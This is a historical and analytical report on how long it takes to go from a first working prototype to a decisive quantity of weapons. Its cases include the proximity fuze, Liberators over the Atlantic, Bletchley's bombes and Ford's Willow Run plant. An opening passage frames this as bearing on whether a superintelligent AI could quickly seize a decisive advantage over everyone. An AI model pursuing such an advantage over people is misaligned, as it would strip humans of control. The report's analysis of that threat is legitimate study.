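# Production ramp-up from first working prototype to decisive quantity

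## What a production ramp-up is and how its length is measured

A production ramp-up is the period in which the output of a new product rises from the first production units to the planned rate. It is part of a longer interval, the production gap, which begins when a device first works and ends when its users hold enough copies to change the outcome of a contest. That number of copies is the decisive quantity, and it depends on the task and the opponent. The proximity fuze of the Second World War illustrates the gap. The fuze, a small radio set in the nose of an anti-aircraft shell, detonated the shell when an aircraft came within range. American scientists test-fired a complete fuze in September 1941, and it worked at the end of its flight. Proximity-fuzed shells first shot down an enemy aircraft on 5 January 1943, about sixteen months later, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics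 Laboratory's *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962).

The gap between a first working prototype and a decisive quantity matters to the claim that a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work, could quickly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If that advantage depends on a physical device, the gap begins once the design works, because somebody still has to make the copies. Denain and Rivière (2026) make the same point about robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, noting that software can be copied almost instantly, whereas each robot needs physical components and a factory.

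### The stages between a prototype and a stock

"Working prototype" here means the first example that performs the intended function under realistic conditions, however it was built, though usually it was built more or less by hand. *Airframe Production* (Mensforth, 1947), a review of British wartime experience by the vice-chairman of Westland Aircraft, describes prototype shops where experienced workers built from drawings soon after they were made, with few special tools. Next comes a pilot run, a small batch that tests the design further and gives the factory its first practice at repeating it. British firms called aircraft from this batch "pre-production". By the end of the war, the usual order was for several prototypes closely followed by a pre-production batch, so that pilots could fly many hours early and find faults before toolmaking had gone too far. In rate production, the plant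 makes units at the planned monthly rate.

The ramp-up is the period between the first production units and rate production, when factories perform poorly. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) attributes the low output to a poorly understood process, which makes the plant run slowly and many units fail. *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) attributes the poor performance to the many discrepancies between the written recipe for the process and how people actually operate it at volume.

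Before any of that can start, the maker needs a producible design, meaning drawings and specifications from which people who never met the designers can make the thing repeatedly. The rush to fly a prototype often left British aircraft firms with what Mensforth called "sketchy" drawings. One night fighter had taken 100,000 hours of design work by its first flight and 311,400 by the time its production drawings were complete. For one heavy bomber the two figures were equal, presumably because the firm had drawn it for production from the start.

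Plant and tools come next. A machine tool, such as a lathe or milling machine, is a powered machine that cuts or shapes metal parts, and it can be used to make many products. A jig guides a tool, a fixture holds the work in place, and a die stamps or forms a part. Toolmakers usually make jigs, fixtures and dies for one design, so a late design change can turn them into scrap. A British wartime airframe had 5,000 to 10,000 parts that needed their own tools, and the average part needed at least two. Mensforth reckoned that by the time the first production aircraft of a new type flew, its makers had spent at least three times as much on toolmaking as on manufacture.

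Components and materials come from other firms, which have their own ramp-ups. Engines, propellers, instruments, guns and similar items made up about half the cost of a typical British aircraft, and the government bought these separately and supplied them to the airframe maker. At the outbreak of war, the larger producers of light alloys were quoting delivery times of nine to ten months or more. The factory also needs trained labour. In British aircraft production, labour ran short first, followed by raw materials. Floor space and equipment were always adequate, so a production forecast based on the number of factories could miss these shortages.

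After a weapon leaves the production line, inspectors still have to accept it, and someone has to ship it and teach people to use it. In October 1942 manufacturers were producing 500 naval fuzes a day, and the Navy flew a tenth of each day's batch back to a proving ground for test firing. It waited until 5,000 fuzed shells had accumulated before sending any to the Pacific. With 450 fuzes a day left after testing, that stock was about eleven days' output, a small part of the sixteen months.

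Several of these stages can run side by side. *Statistical Parameters in Planning Aero-Engine Production* (Atkinson and Harris, 1963), a study from the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, describes a typical jet engine programme in which the firm deals with slow-moving materials, special equipment and parts with long machining cycles before it releases the design to production. Tool design also begins on advance information. Workers can train while builders put up the plant, as Denain and Rivière expect for robot factories, where they think most jobs would not need very advanced skills.

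Overlapping phases leads to waste. Atkinson and Harris write that the more one phase overlaps the next, the less complete the information for decisions in the next phase, and the more likely a wrong decision is. Mensforth gives an example from the end of 1941, when some British designers guessed that forgings would stay scarce and specified high-strength castings instead. The forging industry then expanded successfully, while the designers' choice overloaded the casting industry.

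Other steps are hard to overlap. A toolmaker cannot finish a jig for a part whose shape is still changing, which is why programmes have a design freeze, a decision to stop changing the design so that tooling and production can settle. In wartime, changes continued despite the freezes, and two British aircraft types already in large production took between six and ten essential modifications a month from 1942 to 1944. Overlap between factories was also limited. Mensforth found that a "daughter" firm building another company's aircraft generally had to run at least five to six months behind the parent.

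### Rate, stock and the S-shaped curve

Output per month is a rate, and the number of units made so far is a stock. The rate can be high while the stock is still small. The American aircraft industry built about 13,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 96,000 in 1944, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The nearly 300,000 military aircraft the country built between July 1940 and August 1945 came disproportionately from the later years. A commander fights with the stock, minus losses to the enemy and accidents, so a factory can reach a high rate months before it has made enough units to affect the fighting.

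The production rate usually follows an S-shaped curve. According to Brinkworth (2018), in *On the planning of British aircraft production for the Second World War*, output accelerates while workers learn and practise the job, then climbs at a roughly steady pace, and finally flattens as the plant and workforce approach their limits. By 1940, planners in the British Air Ministry had noticed that this pattern depended only weakly on the type of aircraft or the scale of the operation. If nothing went seriously wrong, a factory reached peak output 13 to 15 months after its first delivery.

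They later described the curve with the logistic formula, which Pierre Verhulst had used in the 1840s for the growth of populations. In the form that suits production,

Y = k / (1 + 10^(a − bX))

where Y is the output in month X, counting the month of the first unit as month 1. The constant k is the ceiling that output approaches, a shifts the curve earlier or later, and b sets how steeply it climbs. Atkinson and Harris fitted the formula to nine production series of British military jet engines from the early 1950s, with each factory's peak rate set at 100. They gave k = 104, a = 1.40 and b = 0.155 as average behaviour. (Their text prints 1.55, but only 0.155 reproduces their result and agrees with the fitted values in their own table.) For a factory with a planned rate of 100 units a month, those constants give the following build-up.

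| Month | Output in the month | Units made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 26 | 85 |
| 9 | 52 | 213 |
| 12 | 77 | 421 |
| 15 | 93 | 687 |
| 18 | 100 | 981 |

After a year and a half the factory has reached its planned rate, but it has made only 981 units, a little over half of the 1,800 it would have made at full rate from the first day. How much the ramp-up matters depends on the decisive quantity. If 100 units are enough, the factory reaches that total in month 7, when output is a third of its peak. If 5,000 are needed and the factory stays at 100 a month, it reaches that total in month 59, nearly five years after the first unit, and the ramp-up accounts for less than a third of the wait.

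Most of the nine engine series took 15 to 21 months from first output to peak, most often 18, but one took 33. Five of the series were for the same engine at five different factories, and those took 15, 16, 18, 20 and 21 months. Atkinson and Harris concluded that neither the size of the engine nor the scale of output made a significant difference, but they called the sample too small for more than tentative findings. In *The time to achieve peak output with special reference to aircraft production* (1949), Stanley had fitted the same curve to aircraft data from several countries. He too found that the rate of growth depended more on "intangible" factors than on simple physical conditions such as the size of the programme or the aircraft. By his averages, as Brinkworth reports them, output under the formula rose from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about nine months in American production and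 about eleven in British.

The logistic curve describes growth but was not derived from its causes. Brinkworth thinks the British planners chose it largely because other fields already used it. They set its constants to fit well near the peak, which made the fit worse in the first months. Atkinson and Harris smoothed their data with a five-month average before fitting, and for three of the nine series they fitted only part of the record because programme changes had disturbed the rest. The curve is a fair guide to how production builds up in an undisturbed factory once it has begun, but it doesn't show how long the factory took to begin.

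### Where the clock starts and stops

That missing beginning is one reason published figures for "how long it takes to get into production" disagree so widely. The aviation sources measured several different things.

| Measured from | Measured to | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of design | Squadrons receive production aircraft | 3 to 5 years | Mensforth |
| First detailed design conference with the Air Ministry | First aircraft reaches a squadron | 24 to 51 months, in a group of lighter types | Brinkworth |
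| First test of an engine | Peak output | 17.6 months on average (American jet engines) | Atkinson and Harris |
| First production engine | Peak output | Mostly 15 to 21 months (British jet engines) | Atkinson and Harris |
| First production delivery | Planned peak rate | 12 to 18 months (aircraft) | Stanley |

The two jet-engine rows give similar figures, 17.6 and 18, but they measure different periods. The American figure, which Atkinson and Harris took from a 1949 Stanford Research Institute study, counts from the first test, so it includes all the work of turning a tested engine into a production engine. The British figure counts only from the end of that work. On these numbers the American firms were considerably faster, but the size of their advantage is uncertain because the samples were small and the study covered American jet engines from before 1950.

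The measured length of a single programme also depends on the start and end dates chosen. The first enemy aircraft was shot down with a proximity fuze almost 29 months after the search for such a fuze began in mid-August 1940. That was about sixteen months after the first complete fuze that worked, about a year after the production contract of January 1942, and about three months after the month in which factories were turning out 500 a day. All four intervals are correct, so a writer could choose one to make production look quick or slow. The choice of end date matters just as much. First use in combat may need only a handful of units, and a factory may reach its peak rate before or after the users have enough.

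From here on, "production gap" means the time from the first working prototype until users have the decisive quantity. It excludes research before the prototype and laboratory demonstrations of single components. Where the records do not show when the quantity became decisive, this report uses the nearest date they do show and labels the result "gap to first use" or "gap to peak rate". The gap to first use is normally a lower bound on the production gap, unless a few units are enough to be decisive. The sixteen-month figure for the fuze is a gap to first use.

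## How many units are enough to be decisive

The decisive quantity can be anything from one unit to many thousands. For a weapon aimed at a countable set of targets, a rough estimate is

units needed = (targets × successful hits per target) ÷ (reliability × share that gets through) + replacement of losses

Reliability is the fraction of units that work when someone uses them. The share that gets through is the fraction of working units that get past the enemy's defences. The last term covers units lost before use, for example in storage, in transport or to enemy raids.

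In an invented example, a country wants to disable 40 air bases with a new missile, and each base needs three hits. Of the missiles fired, 80% work, and 60% of those get through, so each has a 48% chance of hitting. The country needs 250 missiles to get 120 hits, plus 20 to cover losses, for a total of 270. The factory tabulated earlier, with a planned rate of 100 a month, reaches that total in month 10. If better defences cut the share that gets through to 20%, the country needs 770 missiles, which the same factory reaches in month 16.

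The formula gives an average, and the real requirement is usually higher because of chance. If a missile succeeds half the time and one hit is enough, the formula gives two missiles per target, but firing two at each leaves a quarter of the targets unhit. If the enemy can reopen an air base within a month, the attacker needs 250 missiles every month, and the production rate matters more than the stockpile. Reuse lowers the requirement, because for an aircraft or ship that survives its missions, the first term is divided by the number of missions each one completes.

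### Lanchester's square law

The formula treats the enemy as a fixed list of targets. When two forces shoot at each other, each side's losses also reduce its fire. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this during the First World War with a pair of equations. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units, and let b and r be the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units:

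dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB

Multiplying the first equation by bB and the second by rR makes both right-hand sides equal to −brBR. So bB² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle, and Blue wins a fight to the finish if bB² is larger than rR² at the start. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. If Red has twice as many units, R² is four times B², so Blue's units must be more than four times as effective for Blue to win. At exactly four times, both forces dwindle to nothing, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out.

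Under the law, a side is at a disadvantage if it sends new weapons into battle as they leave the factory. Suppose 100 new units, each five times as effective as an older one, meet 200 older units. If the new units fight together, their strength is 5 × 100² = 50,000 against 200² = 40,000, and they win with about 45 left. If they arrive in two batches of 50, each batch has a strength of only 12,500, and the older force destroys both with about 122 units left.

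The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, that it picks a new target once the old one is destroyed, and that losses build up gradually. A linear law fits better in hand-to-hand fighting, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the linear law's constant as the difference between the two sides' strengths, where each side's strength is its effectiveness times its number of units, unsquared. Units that are twice as effective therefore offset a twofold deficit. The square law also fails for weapons that kill many units at once, for missile exchanges in which the first salvo may decide the outcome, and for battles in which most units are out of range. Analysts have applied Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk and the Ardennes, but *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*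 (2025) calls the results for specific battles unsatisfactory and attributes this to the role of chance in combat. The law is a reasonable guide to why numbers matter so much in a gunfight, but a poor way to forecast a particular battle.

### Forty-one aircraft over the Atlantic

In 1942 German submarines (U-boats) gathered in a part of the North Atlantic beyond the reach of almost all land-based aircraft. This "air gap" measured about 300 by 600 miles (Goette 2005, *Britain and the Delay in Closing the Mid-Atlantic "Air Gap"*). An American Liberator bomber could patrol it after mechanics had removed about 2,000 pounds of guns and other equipment and fitted two extra fuel tanks and a new radar. The Royal Air Force's Coastal Command had very few of these very-long-range aircraft.

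| Date | Very-long-range Liberators in service |
|---|---|
| End of September 1941 | 9 |
| February 1942 | 10 |
| February 1943 | About 14, daily average |
| End of March 1943 | 34, of which 20 were operational |
| Mid-May 1943 | 41, including a few Canadian aircraft |

In May 1943 the Allies destroyed 41 German submarines, and their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, withdrew the rest from the mid-Atlantic convoy routes. American factories built about 19,000 Liberator bombers in all, by Goette's count. One Ford plant made 428 in August 1944, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*.

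So few aircraft could matter because they didn't have to sink U-boats to protect a convoy. A U-boat that dived to escape an aircraft had to run on its electric motors, which made it too slow to keep up with the convoy. In early September 1942 a single Liberator forced at least eight submarines to dive, and the convoy lost no ships while it was there. Dönitz wrote in his war diary that he was "gravely concerned" that such air cover would spread. History of War's *No. 120 Squadron (RAF)* credits another Liberator, in December 1942, with sinking one submarine and driving off six more in one engagement.

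By a rough calculation, 41 aircraft could cover a little over two convoys continuously. A sortie could last 14 hours, with at least a third of that near the convoy, so keeping one aircraft overhead around the clock took about five sorties a day. At the March serviceability rate, about 24 of the 41 could fly, and if each flew every second day (an assumed rate), they would make about 12 sorties a day. Covering two convoys was useful because only those under threat needed an air escort, and by then decoded German signals were helping the Allies to identify them.

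Estimates at the time of how many aircraft would be decisive varied widely. In November 1942 the head of Coastal Command, Sir Philip Joubert, thought 40 would close the air gap. Allied planners put the minimum at 80 in January 1943, and in March a conference recommended 260 for the north-west Atlantic alone (Bell 2024, *The Battle of the Atlantic, the "Air Gap," and the Delay*). Joubert's figure looks right in hindsight, but where the aircraft were based also mattered. Bell counts about 45 in the Royal Air Force in April 1943, but on 20 April an Admiralty official still described a large gap, because the western side needed aircraft based in Newfoundland.

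The delay had little to do with building Liberators. When a cabinet committee ordered the conversions in November 1942, Coastal Command already had 33 suitable aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay. A Scottish firm was to convert three a week, but by early February 1943 only two had entered operations, and they had taken 53 and 25 days to convert. Goette mostly blames the earlier delay on Churchill and the air staff, who favoured bombing Germany. Bell argues that this doesn't fully explain it, because the aircraft that closed the gap were already in Coastal Command. He blames muddle among the British services and rivalry between the American army air forces and navy.

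Historians also differ over how much the delay prolonged the battle. The British naval historian Stephen Roskill thought prompt deliveries might have won it up to six months sooner, which Bell considers about right. Bell finds another estimate, of a full year, too optimistic. He calls the Liberators with their new radar essential to the victory, alongside more escort ships, better training and signals intelligence. The Allies also had small aircraft carriers in the area by then. Forty-one aircraft were decisive as an addition to a large force already fighting, and they would probably have achieved much less without it.

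### The codebreaking machines at Bletchley Park

Some of that signals intelligence came from the bombes at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre. A bombe was an electromechanical machine that tested possible settings of Enigma, the German cipher machine. The first began work on 14 March 1940, and a second followed in August. By the end of the war in Europe there were 211, with 263 men and 1,676 women to run them, according to *Historical background*, an edited version of Bletchley's end-of-war report. In *Bombe Numbers*, Jackson adds 145 American machines.

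A few hundred machines could affect fighting across several theatres because every operator on a network generally used the same settings for a day or so. Once the codebreakers had found those settings, they could read the rest of the network's traffic for that period. The British were intercepting tens of thousands of enciphered messages a month, according to *Mechanising the Information War*. But more machines were needed when the enemy changed his equipment. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats added a fourth wheel to their Enigma machines, and Bletchley could not read most of their traffic for about ten months. Captured documents helped it to recover in December. By Jackson's figures, 69 of the 211 British bombes were of types built for four wheels.

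Historians dispute how much this achieved. Harry Hinsley, the official historian of British wartime intelligence and a Bletchley veteran, estimated that the centre's work shortened the war by about two years. Dermot Turing notes in History Answers' *What if the Allies Hadn't Cracked the Enigma Code* that Hinsley did not claim it changed the outcome. John Ferris, the authorised historian of Britain's signals intelligence agency, rates the contribution lower in The National's *Bletchley Park's contribution to Britain's Second World War effort overstated*. MyJoyOnline quotes him as saying that intelligence "never wins a war on its own" because somebody still needs force to act on it. Hinsley's figure covers all of Bletchley's work, so the bombes' share must be smaller.

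### Superior weapons that came in too few units or too late

Other weapons were better than their predecessors and still changed little. The figures below are rounded, and published counts vary somewhat.

| Weapon | Built | Usable | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| British tanks, Somme, September 1916 | 150 of the first type, not all delivered by then | 49 assigned to the attack, about 32 at the start line | Helped to capture a village; no breakthrough |
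| British tanks, Cambrai, November 1917 | About 1,200 of the newer type in all | About 476, of which 378 were fighting tanks | Advance of up to five miles in a day, mostly lost again within weeks |
| V-2 ballistic missile, 1944–45 | About 6,000 | About 3,000 fired | Thousands of deaths, mostly civilian; Allied advance continued |
| Me 262 jet fighter, 1944–45 | About 1,400 | Perhaps 300 in combat, a few dozen on a busy day | Some bombers shot down; bombing continued |
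| Type XXI submarine, 1945 | About 118 commissioned | Two sailed on war patrols | Sank nothing |

The British had roughly ten times as many fighting tanks at Cambrai as at the Somme, but they also had firmer ground and better artillery methods, so numbers explain only part of the difference in results. Reliability was still poor. By the first evening 179 tanks were out of action, 65 because of enemy fire and the rest because they had broken down or got stuck. The British had too few working tanks left to exploit the gap in the German line, and a German counter-attack ten days later took back most of the ground.

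No defence could stop a V-2 in flight, so nearly every missile that worked got through. But each missile carried only about a tonne of explosive, often missed its aiming point by miles, and could be used only once. The whole campaign delivered at most about 3,000 tonnes of warheads. British bombers dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945, and most of the aircraft could fly again.

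The Me 262 was much faster than any Allied fighter, but its engines lasted only about 10 to 25 hours, and fuel and trained pilots were scarce. On 18 March 1945, 37 of the jets attacked about 1,200 American bombers escorted by some 630 fighters. They shot down about a dozen bombers and lost three jets. The exchange favored the Germans, but the Americans lost only 1% of their bombers. By the square law, each jet would have had to be nearly 300 times as effective as an escort for the Germans to win a direct fight, which helps to explain why the jets relied on speed to avoid one.

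The Type XXI submarine was designed to counter the aircraft that had beaten Dönitz's U-boats in 1943. It could stay submerged far longer than earlier U-boats and move much faster underwater. Two went on patrol, but only in the last weeks of the war, when the German army was close to surrender.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The Liberators and the bombes were no more advanced than the V-2 or the Me 262, but fewer were needed because each one produced more of the effect that mattered. A solved Enigma setting could expose the plans of a whole network, while a V-2 wrecked at most a few streets. A few weapons can also be enough if each does enough damage, as with the atomic bombs of August 1945. Reuse also increased the effect of each unit, since a Liberator that drove off one group of submarines could do it again two days later.

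The number of targets mattered at least as much. A few convoys were in danger at any one time, whereas German jets faced more than a thousand bombers on a single raid. The time the opponent had to adapt also mattered. Dönitz understood the threat from long-range aircraft by September 1942, but his boats still had to surface and their replacement was years away. Germany's cipher experts had less reason to look for a remedy because they believed Enigma was unbreakable (Wilcox 2024, *Solving the Enigma*).

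### Using a weapon before there are enough

Early use in small numbers gives the opponent that time. In the missile example, suppose the attacker fires the first 100 missiles in month 7, and the enemy then cuts the share that gets through from 60% to 20%. The first salvo scores 48 hits. The remaining 72 hits now take 450 missiles instead of 150, and the factory doesn't reach the new total of 550 until month 14, four months after the attacker would have had enough missiles by waiting.

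The tank is the usual historical example. Ernest Swinton, one of its early promoters, warned in 1916 against sending tanks into battle a few at a time, and critics of the Somme attack later argued that it had wasted the surprise. The harm seems to have been limited. The Germans widened some trenches and issued more armour-piercing bullets, but they built only about twenty tanks of their own design, and the mass attack at Cambrai still surprised them fourteen months later. The British also learned from the early battles how often tanks broke down and where their armour was too thin.

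Coastal Command wanted the first sets of a new short-wave airborne radar for hunting submarines, but the bomber force got priority. As the Admiralty had feared, the Germans soon recovered a set from a bomber they had shot down and began work on countermeasures. U-boats did not get a detector that could warn them of the new radar until the autumn of 1943, after the battles of May.

Waiting also has disadvantages. In 1942 the British had strips of metal foil that could blind German radar when bombers dropped them in bundles. They feared that the Germans would copy the foil, so bomber crews flew without it for more than a year, until July 1943. German scientists had already worked out the same technique, and their superiors had kept it secret for the same reason.

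## Ford's Willow Run plant and the work of making a design manufacturable

The B-24 Liberator, the bomber that closed the Atlantic air gap, first flew on 29 December 1939, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II*. Its designer, Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego, delivered 7 in 1940 and 169 in 1941. The US Army wanted far more than San Diego could build, so in the autumn of 1940 it set up a production pool of several companies. At first the car maker Ford was to supply only "knock-down" kits, sets of parts for 100 aircraft a month, which new Consolidated and Douglas plants at Fort Worth and Tulsa would assemble. The contracts for the new factories followed in February and March 1941. According to History of War, planners raised the target that spring to 350 aircraft a month, with Ford to make 150 kits and 200 complete aircraft.

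Ford's head of production, Charles Sorensen, had visited San Diego and disliked what he saw. He later wrote that workers built each bomber much as a tailor fits a suit, and finished it outdoors on a steel fixture that the California sun bent out of shape. He spent that night at his hotel sketching a plant that would turn out one bomber an hour. On 28 March 1941 workers began clearing trees for it at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti in Michigan. Six months and $47 million later the plant was ready to train its workforce. In his memoir, which Strategos' *Willow Run* reproduces, Sorensen claimed that it "came through on schedule".

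### What the plant produced

These are the numbers of B-24s the Army Air Forces accepted from each factory, as listed in *Aircraft and Equipment*, its official wartime tables.

| Plant | 1940–41 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 176 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
| Ford, Willow Run | – | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | – | 9 | 1,123 | 1,611 | – | 2,743 |
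| North American, Dallas | – | – | 61 | 905 | – | 966 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | – | 8 | 394 | 562 | – | 964 |

Willow Run averaged 108 aircraft a month in 1943 and 333 a month in 1944. Published figures for its best month conflict, most likely because Ford's own count included kits. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum account, gives 453 aircraft in April 1944, while History of War gives 428 in August. Ford celebrated its 6,000th B-24 in September 1944, but the official count is only 5,306 complete aircraft delivered by the end of that year. Ford built another 2,685 after the celebration, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The total, 8,685, equals the official 6,792 complete aircraft plus the 1,893 kits that the museum lists separately. If the April figure also includes kits, August was probably the best month for complete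 aircraft. The official tables can't confirm this, because they give monthly output for each type of aircraft but only yearly output for each plant.

The early monthly figures probably have the same problem. The Henry Ford gives 56 aircraft for 1942, compared with the official figure of 24, and then 37, 70, 96 and 146 for January to April 1943. If those were all complete aircraft, the official total for 1943 would leave an average of only 118 a month for the rest of the year, fewer than in April. The monthly figures are still a fair guide to how fast production was speeding up.

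Sorensen's "bomber an hour" is roughly accurate only if we count working hours. In April 1944, Ford's workers made 453 aircraft in 468 working hours, over two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Counting every hour in the month, they made one every 95 minutes.

### Why a flying aircraft was not a producible one

Although Ford was copying a proven bomber, the B-24, it delivered almost nothing for more than a year after the building was ready. Ford spent much of that time finding out exactly what the bomber consisted of. Drawings existed for only about 80% of it, and many contradicted each other. Consolidated had been making the bomber in small batches, and its foremen knew things that nobody had written down. When they improved a part, they often altered the tool or template without updating the drawing.

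Some of the contradictions came from lofting, the method for defining an aircraft's curved surfaces. Ordinary dimensions can't fully describe a skin that curves in two directions, so draughtsmen drew full-size cross-sections of the aircraft, taken at regular intervals, on large boards. Toolmakers built a steel skeleton from these sections, covered it with plaster to make a solid model of the surface, and shaped their tools to fit it. Other draughtsmen drew the individual parts. At San Diego, when the loft board and the part drawing showed an edge in different places, a skilled worker made the parts fit. Ford had to redo the drawings because of these mismatches, according to Johnstone's *Second Source Manufacturing* (2023).

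The old drawings also left out many tolerances. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its stated size and still be acceptable. If ten parts sit end to end and each may be half a millimetre too long, the row may be five millimetres too long, and the holes at its far end won't line up with those in the adjoining piece. A craftsman with both pieces in front of him can trim one or drill through the two together. But Ford planned for parts that fitted without adjustment, made by people who had never built an aircraft. It also had to send kits to Texas and Oklahoma, where nobody could walk across the shop to ask what a drawing meant. Each kit filled two lorries and contained about 80% of a bomber's parts.

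Ford's engineers redrew the whole aircraft. By one count they turned about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000, each simpler to follow than the original. Johnstone says they redid 30,000, and Strategos lists 25,000 initial drawings. The counts may differ because they include different things. The engineers divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and those into 69 subassemblies, so that many teams could work at once without crowding into one fuselage. Aircraft then moved down four parallel lines, which merged into two and finally one, according to The Henry Ford's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944*.

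When North American received the new drawings for its Dallas plant, it found them inadequate and redrew them all again. Ford had also been slow to tell the Dallas plant about design changes. Whether a design is producible evidently depends on the factory, its machines and the experience of its workers.

Ford built 21,000 jigs and fixtures for the B-24 during a national shortage of machine tools, but used only 11,000. It scrapped the rest, some because the original drawings had errors and others because the Army or Consolidated had since changed the design.

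### Steel dies and the cost of a change

Aircraft makers generally stamped their sheet parts with soft metal dies, which they could cast quickly and melt down when a part changed. They also objected that hard dies would damage the aluminium. Ford used hard steel dies, as it did for cars, without damaging the aluminium. The Henry Ford museum describes the steel dies as more precise and longer-lasting. Their precision mattered because consistent parts needed less fitting at assembly.

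The drawback was that a steel die took longer to make and was harder to alter. Whether it paid off depended on how many parts the factory could stamp before the next change. Suppose a steel die costs $5,000 and each part from it then needs $1 of labour, while a soft die costs $500 and each part needs $4 because workers have to correct the shape by hand. (These prices are invented.) The two methods cost the same at

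n = (5,000 − 500) ÷ (4 − 1) = 1,500 parts

For 6,000 parts, the steel die costs $11,000 in all and the soft die $24,500, not counting replacements for worn soft dies. If the Army changes the part after 400 aircraft, the steel die will have cost $5,400 and the soft die $2,100, and a factory using steel dies must also wait for a new one.

Willow Run eventually made enough aircraft to justify steel dies for many parts. But it received the most changes during its first two years, when it was making the fewest aircraft to spread the cost over. Ford had chosen the method best suited to full output, and this choice meant the plant took longer to reach full output.

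### Freezing a design during a war

A design freeze would have solved much of this, and aircraft manufacturers asked the government for one early in the expansion. The Army considered building its programme around a few settled models, but according to *The Production Record*, this hope "proved to be an illusion". Crews needed protection against sand in the desert and against cold in the Arctic. Bombers needed more armour and guns, and the equipment for communications and finding targets changed very quickly. A B-24 for hunting submarines had to carry different equipment from one that bombed factories. Some changes were needed to make the aircraft safe to fly.

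At Willow Run, each design change could require new tools and a rearranged assembly line. Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation into waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and again in February 1943. Critics had begun to call the plant "Will it Run". Ford's managers told Truman that design changes were causing the delays, but he was unimpressed.

The Army's compromise was the modification centre. The factory kept building a standard model, and a separate workshop then added the latest changes and whatever the aircraft's destination required. The idea came from Britain, where in 1941 General George Brett saw how much work the British were doing on newly arrived American aircraft. The first American centre opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in late January 1942. The Army had expected the manufacturers to run the centres, but they were too busy, so it turned to the airlines, which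 had maintenance shops. Twelve centres were operating by July 1942, and 28 opened in all, though never all at once. At their peak they employed more than 45,000 people.

A part that took minutes to install on the assembly line could take hundreds of hours to install on a finished aircraft at a modification centre, where people often worked outdoors with a tarpaulin over the cockpit. One aircraft took 9,000 hours to build and a further 8,000 to modify.

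One estimate, that modification took between 25% and 50% of all the labour that went into American military aircraft, seems too high for the industry as a whole. The main aircraft, engine and propeller makers employed more than 1.3 million people at the end of 1943, and the modification centres' peak staff was equal to about 3.5% of that. Army depots also did a great deal of modification. Two large bases in Europe had about 28,000 men, but adding those men still brings the total to less than 6%. *The Production Record* gives a range of a dozen to "many hundred" man-hours of modification per aircraft, with heavy bombers needing the most. In January 1944 San Diego was building a B-24 in 14,500 man-hours, so even 900 hours of modification would have added only about 6%. The estimate of 25% to 50% may be right for particular types or periods.

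The seven centres that served the B-24 also added time between the factory and the front. By January 1945 more than 900 new B-24s were waiting for modification, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). That was about two months' output from all the plants still building them. By then the centres were giving priority to the larger B-29 bomber, so the queue also reflected the Army's reduced need for B-24s.

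*The Production Record* concludes that before 1944 the Army could have reduced this work substantially only by allowing production delays that it considered unacceptable. In the summer of 1944, once output was high enough, the Army began moving changes back onto the assembly lines. By the end of August it had agreed on this with the makers of the B-24 and four other types.

### Workers and housing

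The plant also needed tens of thousands of workers, but it was about 30 miles from Detroit, and the nearby towns were too small to house them. The government put up dormitories and small houses and brought in 1,000 trailers. The resulting settlement, Willow Village, eventually held more than 15,000 people, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. The plant employed more than 42,000 by the end of 1943, so most workers must have lived elsewhere, and many commuted long distances.

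Long commutes and trailer housing gave workers reason to leave, and other war plants were hiring. In 1942, aircraft companies had to hire 2,100 workers for every 1,000 they added to their workforce. At that rate, building a workforce of 42,000 would have taken about 88,000 hires. Ford trained new employees in classes at the plant, including specialised ones for riveters, and lost some of that training whenever a worker left. Riveters had much to learn, since each B-24 contained more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. Absence was also a problem, with between 6% and 8% of the industry's workers away at any time in 1943 and 1944.

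These national figures can't show how much of Willow Run's delay came from labour. Turnover was lower in aircraft factories than in most other munitions plants, and other aircraft makers faced it too. Ford's problems with drawings and tools were more unusual, so they probably explain more of the difference between Willow Run and other aircraft plants.

### Whether the plant came too late

Critics have argued that Willow Run failed when the Army needed it. In 1942 Consolidated's San Diego plant delivered almost 47 times as many B-24s as Willow Run did. Ford was so late with its kits that Consolidated had to ship substitutes from San Diego to keep the Fort Worth and Tulsa plants working. In September 1943 the Army's procurement command suggested that the government take over Willow Run. The plant also contributed nothing important to closing the Atlantic air gap, because the British had most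 of the B-24s they needed before it was producing in quantity.

Ford's defenders can point to 1944, when Willow Run built 42% of all B-24s. According to History of War, the airframes it made that August weighed half as much as those the entire German aircraft industry made in its best month. The plant was also efficient by then. Johnstone compared all five B-24 plants by man-hours per pound of airframe and found that only Ford eventually did better than San Diego, which had cut its labour from 24,800 man-hours per aircraft in January 1943 to 14,500 a year later. Ford had started out needing more man-hours per pound than San Diego had for its own first aircraft.

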